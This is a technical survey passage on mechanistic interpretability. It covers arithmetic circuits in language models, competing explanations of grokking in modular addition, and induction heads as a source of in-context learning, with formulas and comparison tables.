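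Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared autoencoders on trained Pythia models with autoencoders on the same models with random weights. They used a related score, in which the language model judges whether the highlighted words in a text are the right ones for a feature. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the gap was clearer for small models. As a control, they gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

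The control suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. Suppose that a word's vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of properties of which only a few are active and the columns of D are their directions. A layer with random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

which contains the same short list of active properties in new directions. An autoencoder can therefore find sparse features without the network having learned anything. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear parts of a network, but in simulations with small random networks the sparse structure survived those as well, and may even have become stronger.

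Features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score whether or not the network uses it.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. In earlier work on chess, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. The objection applies to average interpretability scores as evidence of learned computation. It applies less to features that researchers have tested by intervention, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas features for California ones. A network with random weights can't name state capitals, so the swap would have no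 correct answer to redirect.

### Arithmetic by overlapping heuristics

Even a unique and stable circuit may have no short description. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four pretrained language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, the main example, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the later layers produce the answer. Holding everything outside this circuit at its average activation preserved 96 per cent of the difference in the right answer's score between the intact network and a fully ablated one.

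About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, were enough for each of the four arithmetic operations. Most of them follow simple rules. One neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. When the right answer is 158, for example, many such neurons each raise its score slightly, and together they put it ahead of the alternatives. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

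The researchers defined the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, then used a program that assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type. Ablating all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the matching prompts by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and reduced it less on prompts that didn't match. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because each prompt matches several rules, and the other neurons still make the right answer more likely.

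A complete account of this behaviour would be very long. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, so the four operations together use between 7,500 and 9,300 different neurons. By contrast, the subtraction method taught in schools can be written in a few lines and works for numbers of any length.

Llama3-8B calculates using many neurons that favour answers fitting simple patterns, but this summary doesn't predict which calculations it will get wrong. Prompts it got wrong matched slightly more of these heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right, but the neurons gave the right answer less total support. Predicting errors would require knowing the strength of each neuron's contribution as well as its type.

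This limit comes from the behaviour, not from a particular method of finding circuits, and it doesn't apply to every circuit. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for closing a string that has only 12 nodes, though they had trained the network to be sparse. The account of arithmetic might also become shorter with a better choice of rule types, because Nikankin and colleagues chose the types themselves. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers using groups of features on parallel paths, some estimating the size of the answer and others computing its last digit. That description is shorter, but it still combines partial rules and covers a narrower task.

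Nikankin and colleagues point out that their models read a multi-digit number as a single token. The school method works digit by digit, so a model that reads digits separately might do arithmetic differently. The prompts also required an immediate answer, and a model that writes out its working could follow a longer procedure.

### Circuits across training and scale

Circuit explanations would be of little practical use if every new version of a model needed a new one. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits for four simple tasks, including the name task, in Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They used copies of the models saved at 154 points during training on 300 billion tokens.

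Individual heads often changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The overall procedure remained much the same. To check this, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect on performance passed through each expected step, such as the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. The shares were generally above 50 per cent and didn't shift abruptly when heads changed roles. They were also high in the larger models, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked the duplicate token heads that those models used.

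A description in terms of roles therefore stays accurate for longer than a list of heads. It can also stay short as the model grows, while the list gets longer. Across the four tasks, model size correlated with the number of parts in the circuit at 0.6 to 0.9.

The evidence has some weaknesses. With a share of 50 per cent, the model could also reach the answer by other routes. Tigges and colleagues also found their circuits with a version of edge attribution patching, so some of the apparent changes in circuit membership may be noise of the kind that Méloux and colleagues measured. The evidence that heads change roles is stronger, because separate tests of each head's behaviour support it.

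All the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, and Sun and Toneva's comparison suggests that this matters. They found high scores within each model family, which supports the claim that a procedure can persist across scale. But the score between Pythia and GPT-2 was low, which suggests that a different family may need its own explanation. Tigges and colleagues had already found that the heads suppressing repeated names lower the score of the right answer in GPT-2 small, but lower the score of the wrong answer in Pythia.

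Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show less consistency. Nikankin and colleagues provide some evidence on this from arithmetic in a single model, Pythia-6.9B. They followed it from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. At each earlier stage, neurons in the final set of heuristics accounted on average for 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution, and the model built up the rest of the set gradually.

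## Delayed generalisation in modular addition, explained both ways

Describing how a pretrained language model does arithmetic takes thousands of neurons. A small transformer trained only on modular addition is much easier to describe, and researchers have worked out most of its circuit. Oddly, it fits the training examples long before it gets new ones right. Both the statistical and circuit-level traditions have tried to explain this delay.

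### The task and the delay

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus p, so sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, 3 + 6 = 2. There are only p² possible input pairs, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3.

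In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this kind. Their best-known run was on division modulo 97, using half the table for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. They called this late generalisation "grokking".

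The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations, when 25 to 30 per cent of the entries were used for training, removing 1 per cent of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) notes that the delay is marked when the training fraction is close to the minimum needed for perfect generalisation.

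Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the amount of data needed to generalise compared with most other changes to training. But grokking occurred in their division run without weight decay, so weight decay isn't always necessary.

### The Fourier circuit

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on addition modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training, and the network generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They then worked out how the trained network computes its answers.

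It places the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the wrapping happens automatically because a full turn leads back to the same point. The network computes this in three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a vector, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
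2. The attention heads and neurons combine these with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For 3 + 6 modulo 7 with k = 1, each number is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 6 is at 308.6 degrees, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The identities give a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) ≈ 0.97. These belong to the angle 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

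| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads its nearest rivals by 0.38. Adding a second frequency increases the lead to 1.60. Using several frequencies matters much more modulo 113. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

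The second step requires multiplication, which is difficult for neurons that only add weighted inputs. Attention can multiply, because a head multiplies the information it brings from each position by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. Two of the four heads formed the required products for one frequency each, while the other two mainly amplified the embeddings. The neurons therefore had to form the remaining products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a combination of such products at a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation.

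Nanda and colleagues also tested the circuit by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. The five frequencies pass through ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. This is unusually strong evidence for a circuit, because it shows that the frequencies are both necessary and sufficient. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

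### Measuring the circuit during training

This network's test accuracy rises suddenly, but the circuit behind it forms gradually. To show this, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output scores keep only the five key frequencies. It falls if the Fourier circuit can already answer the questions, even when other parts of the network outweigh it in the full output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing those five frequencies. A memorised answer should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should have little effect on it. If excluded loss rises while ordinary training loss stays low, the network has begun to answer the training questions with the Fourier circuit instead of memory.

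| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network builds the circuit while its training and test losses barely change. The sum of squared weights falls during this period, and more steeply during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised answers. On this account, the jump in test accuracy comes from removing the memorised answers after the circuit has formed.

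The measures couldn't have forecast the jump, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify its key frequencies. Barez and colleagues describe this as typical of progress measures, which researchers derive at the end of training and then apply to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of excluded loss that can be calculated without knowing the key frequencies. It removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss. But researchers would still have to know in advance that the network would use frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come.

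### A late change from lazy to rich training

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay without referring to specific parts of the network. It proposes that a network first fits its training data in the lazy regime, where its features barely change, and only later learns the features that generalise. The delay should then depend on how lazy the network is at the start and how poorly its initial features suit the task.

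They tested this on a problem simple enough to analyse. The target is half the square of a weighted sum of D random inputs, and the network is

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

Here N is the number of neurons, α is the output scale that controls laziness, and ε sets how well the initial features suit a quadratic target. In the network's initial kernel, linear functions have eigenvalue 1/D and quadratic functions only 2ε/D². A lazy network therefore fits a linear function first, which raises its test loss, and it needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn the quadratic target. A network that learns features needs closer to D examples. With a dataset between these two sizes, the network can generalise only after its features change.

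The experiments were consistent with this. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α eliminated it. Better initial features also shortened the delay, but the network ended with a higher test loss because it had less need to learn new features. Kumar and colleagues also held α fixed and used the eigenvectors of the starting kernel as labels. The network generalised at once when the labels followed the top eigenvector, grokked when they followed the 70th, and never generalised when they followed the 100th.

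The most useful test for comparing the two traditions used the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Reducing the output scale, α, to 0.15 almost eliminated the delay, with the architecture, optimiser and task unchanged. This shows that the output scale affects the delay, but it doesn't reveal the algorithm, because α is a single number that contains no information about sines and cosines.

*Omnigrok* (2022) offers a rival explanation, attributing grokking to a mismatch in how the training and test losses depend on the size of the weights. If the starting weights are too large, the network can fit the training set while staying close to them, but solutions that generalise have smaller weights. Kumar and colleagues reply that large weights matter because they make training lazy. On MNIST, where large starting weights had produced grokking, they removed it by reducing α without changing those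 weights. They also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with no weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew.

Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found that their transformers didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. The setups differ in architecture, loss and the share of the table used for training (90 per cent against 30), so both results can be right. Weight decay may speed up a change that sometimes happens anyway. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports this view with an analysis in which the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards a rich one while still fitting the training data. It notes that this change tends to come much later and less sharply without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

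In practice, grokking may just be a sign of poor starting conditions. Nam and colleagues recommend starting in the rich regime by lowering the ratio of weight size to target size, for example with larger targets or smaller starting weights. But the lazy-to-rich account doesn't predict how many steps the delay lasts, and Kumar and colleagues say they have no sharp formula for the time or data needed.

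### How the embeddings organise themselves

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, do estimate the number of steps, but for a simpler network. Each number i has a trainable vector Eᵢ. The network adds the vectors of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. The task is ordinary rather than modular addition.

If the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, and its vectors satisfy

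E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈

then the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and must give the same answer, even if 5 + 9 wasn't in the training set. Training produces such equalities when it includes two sums with the same answer. Each equality restricts where the vectors can lie, and with enough of them the only arrangement left is an evenly spaced line, on which every sum comes out right.

Liu and colleagues replaced the real loss with an effective one, the average squared violation of these equalities. Gradient descent on it is linear, so they could calculate how fast each kind of irregularity shrinks. Two rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line breaks no equality. The next smallest, λ₃, sets the time to reach the evenly spaced line, in steps of roughly

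1/(λ₃η)

where η is the learning rate of the vectors. If λ₃ is zero, some irregularity never disappears and the network doesn't generalise.

For the numbers 0 to 9, λ₃ is usually zero when the training set contains less than about 40 per cent of the 55 possible sums. Above that threshold it tends to grow with more data, so the delay shortens. Trained networks had the same threshold. The predicted number of steps followed the measured trend but didn't match the values closely, perhaps because the effective loss leaves out the decoder.

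Competition with the decoder also explains why generalisation can be late. A decoder that learns fast can memorise the answers before the vectors are in order. When Liu and colleagues varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, some networks generalised promptly, some grokked, some only memorised and some failed to fit even the training set. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, heavy dropout removed the delay, and the network generalised in fewer than 1,000 steps.

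This account describes individual embeddings, so it's less purely macroscopic than Kumar and colleagues'. It also predicts that the embeddings form a line, not the circle that modular addition requires. Liu and colleagues saw the transformer's embeddings form a circle when the model generalised, but this doesn't follow from their formula for λ₃.

### Grokking as a phase transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use sample size, noise and width as control variables instead of training time. They consider a network trained with random noise until its weights reach equilibrium, and calculate the probability distribution of a neuron's weights at that point.

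In Rubin and colleagues' simpler model, a student network learns from a teacher defined by a single direction. They summarise each student neuron by Φ, the overlap between its weights and the teacher's direction. The probability of a value of Φ is roughly e^(−d·S(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs, so for large d almost all neurons sit where S is lowest. With little data, the lowest point is at Φ = 0, where a neuron's weights have no overlap with the teacher's direction. As the data increase, S develops other low points near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1. When these become as low as the one at zero, some neurons move to them while the rest stay near zero, like droplets forming in a vapour. With still more data, all the neurons move to the points near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1.

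The transition depends on the combination

u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, N is the width, σ² is the noise and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. In one version of the model it occurs at u ≈ 30.2. Doubling the data multiplies u by four, as does cutting the width to a quarter. The calculated distribution of Φ matched experiments on both sides of the transition, which the researchers crossed by changing the noise. They also derive a transition point for a two-layer network that learns modular addition.

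This explains why neurons can acquire a feature abruptly, but it doesn't explain the delay, because a theory of equilibrium doesn't describe how the network changes during training. Rubin and colleagues suggest that behaviour over time often resembles behaviour as data increase. Their approximation also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance, the most striking part of grokking, though they found the same change in features with finite datasets.

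### Competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, combine the two kinds of explanation. They assume that a network can contain a memorising circuit and a generalising one, but describe each by an aggregate quantity, its efficiency. A circuit is efficient if it strongly supports the right answers with small weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so over time it favours the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

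Memorising needs more weight for every extra example, while a general rule needs the same weight however many examples there are. In a simplified version, if memorising costs m per example and the general rule costs G in total, the costs are equal at a dataset size of G/m. Varma and colleagues call this break-even point D_crit, and it leads to predictions about networks that lose some of their ability to generalise, or gain only part of it:

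- In ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to low test accuracy when it continues training on fewer than D_crit examples. The change should be sharp around D_crit.
- The accuracy left after ungrokking shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which penalises both circuits at the same rate and so doesn't change which is cheaper.
- In semi-grokking, a network trained on about D_crit examples generalises late and only partly, because neither circuit has a clear advantage.

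Varma and colleagues confirmed these predictions in one-layer transformers. They also confirmed that the memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the generalising circuit doesn't. Ungrokking is particularly good evidence, because few people would have expected a network to forget a rule that still fits all its training data. However, the account doesn't cover grokking without weight decay, and it relies on other work, such as Nanda and colleagues', to show that a generalising circuit exists.

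None of these accounts clearly applies to a model without a neural network's internal features. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) points out that no theory available at the time could explain grokking in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict from the similarity between inputs. Delayed generalisation may therefore have several causes.

### Deriving the Fourier features

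Theorists have also tried to derive the sines and cosines from the task and the training method, without first looking inside a trained network. One approach uses the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the next-highest score on the hardest example, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Many training methods tend to increase the margin once the network fits its data. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), by Morwani and colleagues, shows that in simplified networks trained on modular addition, maximising the margin produces sines and cosines, known as Fourier features.

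The table for 3 + 6 gives some intuition for this. If the total strength of the scores is fixed, a network modulo 7 has a lead of 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 when it divides the strength between two, and 1.17 with all three. By this reasoning, a network modulo 113 should use all 56 frequencies, but the one that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five. Margin maximisation therefore accounts better for why networks use frequencies than for how many they use. It also doesn't predict when training will reach the solution it describes.

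Kunin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, follow the course of training in a two-layer network whose neurons square their input. Squaring produces the required multiplication. If a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), its square contains

2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + ψ) = cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ)

Only the term with a + b is useful. The others cancel if several neurons share a frequency and have evenly spread phases φ and ψ. Kunin and colleagues found groups of neurons like this in their trained networks.

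They predict that the network learns frequencies one at a time, from the strongest in the input pattern to the weakest. In a test modulo 20, they represented the numbers by shifted copies of a pattern made from three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves in steps. Saxe and colleagues calculated similar stepwise learning for linear networks. But the usual input, with a single 1 marking each number, contains all frequencies at equal strength, so strength can't determine which ones the network learns first. That must then depend on the random starting weights, which fits the finding of Nanda and colleagues that different starting weights led to different frequencies.

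*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives an equation that suggests how a small initial advantage can grow. To leading order, gradient descent changes neuron m's output weight for answer j in proportion to

Σₖ (αₘᵏ)² cos(ωₖ j + 2φₘᵏ)

where αₘᵏ and φₘᵏ are the amplitude and phase of frequency k in the neuron's input weights, and ωₖ is 2πk/p. The amplitude is squared, so a frequency that starts 10 per cent stronger gets a 21 per cent larger push. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise tracks which frequency wins in each neuron, and finds that networks with squaring neurons can generalise on this task. That makes the simplification reasonable as a way to study the origin of the features, but these networks have no attention, and a transformer can combine the same features differently.

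### Clocks, pizzas and other algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other gave every position the same fixed attention, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. Both learned circular embeddings and answered every question correctly, but by different methods.

The ordinary transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other averaged the two points on the circle. This midpoint always lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint, hence the name Pizza. It needs no multiplication, only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The score it gives to answer c is

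|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes some questions harder than others. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the factor is 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, although both sums equal 2. With k = 2, the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.90, so a second circle can make up for the first where the first is weak.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. With only the strongest circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent. The ordinary transformer was 100 per cent accurate with three circles, and its errors with one circle didn't depend on a − b.

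Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly learned the Pizza and those with more learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out what algorithms these networks used, leaving that for later work.

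The Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles, favour the answer for which a + b − c is zero, and add up the scores from several circles. Zhong and colleagues prove that a factor of cos(w(a − b)/2) appears whenever a network combines the circular coordinates of a and b by symmetric addition alone, so the Pizza is roughly the Clock without multiplication. They suggest that some networks may be hybrids, with some circles of each type. The shared features explain why the answers are right, but they don't cover non-circular networks, and predicting which questions fail after an ablation requires knowing which version the network uses.

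### Predictions compared

No account predicts the epoch at which Nanda and colleagues' transformer generalises. The macroscopic accounts predict what changes the delay or makes features appear, but only the circuit accounts predict what happens if a particular frequency or circle is removed. A dash in the table means the account makes no specific prediction on that question.

| Account | Algorithm | Time of the jump | Amount of data | Weight decay | Ablation |
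|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier circuit (Nanda and colleagues) | Clock | After the circuit has formed, during cleanup | — | Drives circuit formation and cleanup | Removing key frequencies ruins performance; removing the others helps |
| Clock and Pizza (Zhong and colleagues) | Depends on attention and width | — | — | — | With one circle left, a Pizza network fails at particular values of a − b |
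| Lazy to rich (Kumar and colleagues) | — | Later with a larger output scale or less suitable initial features | Delay only in an intermediate range | Not required | — |
| Representation learning (Liu and colleagues) | Evenly spaced embeddings, for ordinary addition | Roughly 1/(λ₃η) steps | Threshold near 40% for the numbers 0 to 9; faster above it | Changes the balance between embeddings and decoder | — |
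| Phase transition (Rubin and colleagues) | Neurons specialise in features of the target | — | Features appear abruptly at a critical amount | With the noise, sets the spread of the weights | — |
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Assumes a memorising and a generalising circuit | Late, because the generalising circuit is slower to learn | Generalisation is lost below D_crit | Required, but its strength doesn't affect accuracy after ungrokking | — |
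| Feature learning in steps (Kunin and colleagues) | Fourier features | Strongest frequencies first | — | — | — |

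## The sudden onset of in-context learning, explained both ways

Language models can pick up a pattern from their input text without any change to their weights. Like grokking, this ability, called in-context learning, can appear abruptly during training.

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how well a model does a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. The other is how much easier late tokens in a text are to predict than early ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used the second measure, comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. They proposed that most of the difference comes from one kind of circuit.

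### How an induction head works

An induction head completes the sequence A B … A with B. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zelinka, and the model reads the name as two tokens, "Zel" and "inka". The next time "Zel" occurs, the head finds the earlier "Zel" and predicts "inka". The rule works for any A and B, so the name doesn't have to occur in the training data.

This takes two attention heads in different layers:

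1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "inka" now also records that "Zel" came just before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Zel" looks for a position that records "Zel" as the preceding token. It finds "inka", attends to it and raises its score.

A head determines where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. Without the first step, the key at "inka" would contain no information about "Zel", so a standard one-layer transformer can't form an induction head. The circuit can also be built in at least one other way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head attends to the previous "Zel" and copies its position, and that the later head then attends to the position after it.

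"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" could trace the mechanism of induction heads through the weights only in small models with attention layers but no MLP layers. For larger models, it defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and raise the model's score for that token as the next one.

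### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability. The gap then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in small and large models. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

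Individual predictions changed as expected from the circuit. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. A general improvement in the use of context wouldn't obviously produce that error.

Still, induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. At this point in training, the network might learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only about 15 training snapshots.

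Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They replaced the key at position j with a mixture,

k′(j) = s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j − 1)

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. The key at "inka" can now include "Zel" without help from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier than before. This is good evidence that access to the preceding token was what held the models back. It is weaker evidence that induction heads do all the work afterwards, since other mechanisms could use the same information.

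### What happens without the heads

The most direct test is to remove the induction heads from a trained model. In small attention-only models, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had ordinary neurons, it greatly reduced in-context learning, but some of that loss could come from disrupting interactions between heads and neurons. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models. They rate their evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with neurons, and medium and only correlational for large models.

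They also give some suggestive examples from the large models. One head that copies random sequences also attends to the corresponding word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another handles lines such as "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a colour or a month with an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing. These heads meet the narrow definition but do more than literal copying. A few examples don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

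Later ablations suggest that the answer depends on how in-context learning is measured. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes few-shot accuracy mainly to function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. These heads overlap little with induction heads and tend to sit slightly deeper in the network. Literal copying can't complete a prompt such as "Japan Tokyo, France Paris, Italy" with "Rome", because "Italy" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. The two kinds of head aren't completely separate, though, because function-vector heads also score fairly high on tests for induction, and induction heads score fairly high on tests for function vectors.

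This undermines the inference from "induction heads reduce the loss on late tokens" to "induction heads explain few-shot learning". It doesn't contradict the ablations in small models, which measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Redundancy is another complication, as it was with the name movers in GPT-2 small. According to *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network can form several induction heads whose contributions add up, and the others can compensate when the strongest is removed.

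### Which data produce the ability

The circuit explains how a model continues a repeated sequence, but not when the circuit will form. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens does not hold for every model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in models with about 1 billion parameters, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens on one text collection, DCLM, and after about 6 billion on another, the Pile.

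Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, varied the data directly. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Their transformers saw eight labelled drawings and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels in its weights or look for a matching drawing in the context.

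To find out which a trained network had done, the researchers gave it two new characters, with four drawings of each, and labelled the characters 0 and 1 at random. The network could solve this only by in-context learning. In a second test, they asked it for the label of a familiar character that was missing from the context, which it could give only from memory.

Chan and colleagues called a training sequence bursty if the character to be labelled appeared three times in the context. A larger share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced memorisation. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Varying the drawings of a character did too, which surprised them because it makes the task harder, but it hindered memorisation more than in-context learning. In some runs, in-context learning appeared first and then faded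 as the network memorised more.

Language models have both abilities, and the frequency of words suggests a reason. Chan and colleagues drew characters with probability

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

where x is a character's rank by frequency. They used 12,800 characters, including rotated and mirrored versions. At α = 0, all are equally common, and the networks learned in context but memorised nothing. As α rose, memorisation of the common characters improved and in-context learning declined. Near α = 1, the networks did both well. At that value, the ten commonest characters make up about 29 per cent of the draws, while thousands of others each appear rarely. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a law with an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may be different under other training conditions.

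The data alone weren't enough to produce in-context learning. Recurrent networks of the same depth and size, which read a sequence one step at a time without attention, never learned in context when trained on the same data.

### A model of the jump with two parameters

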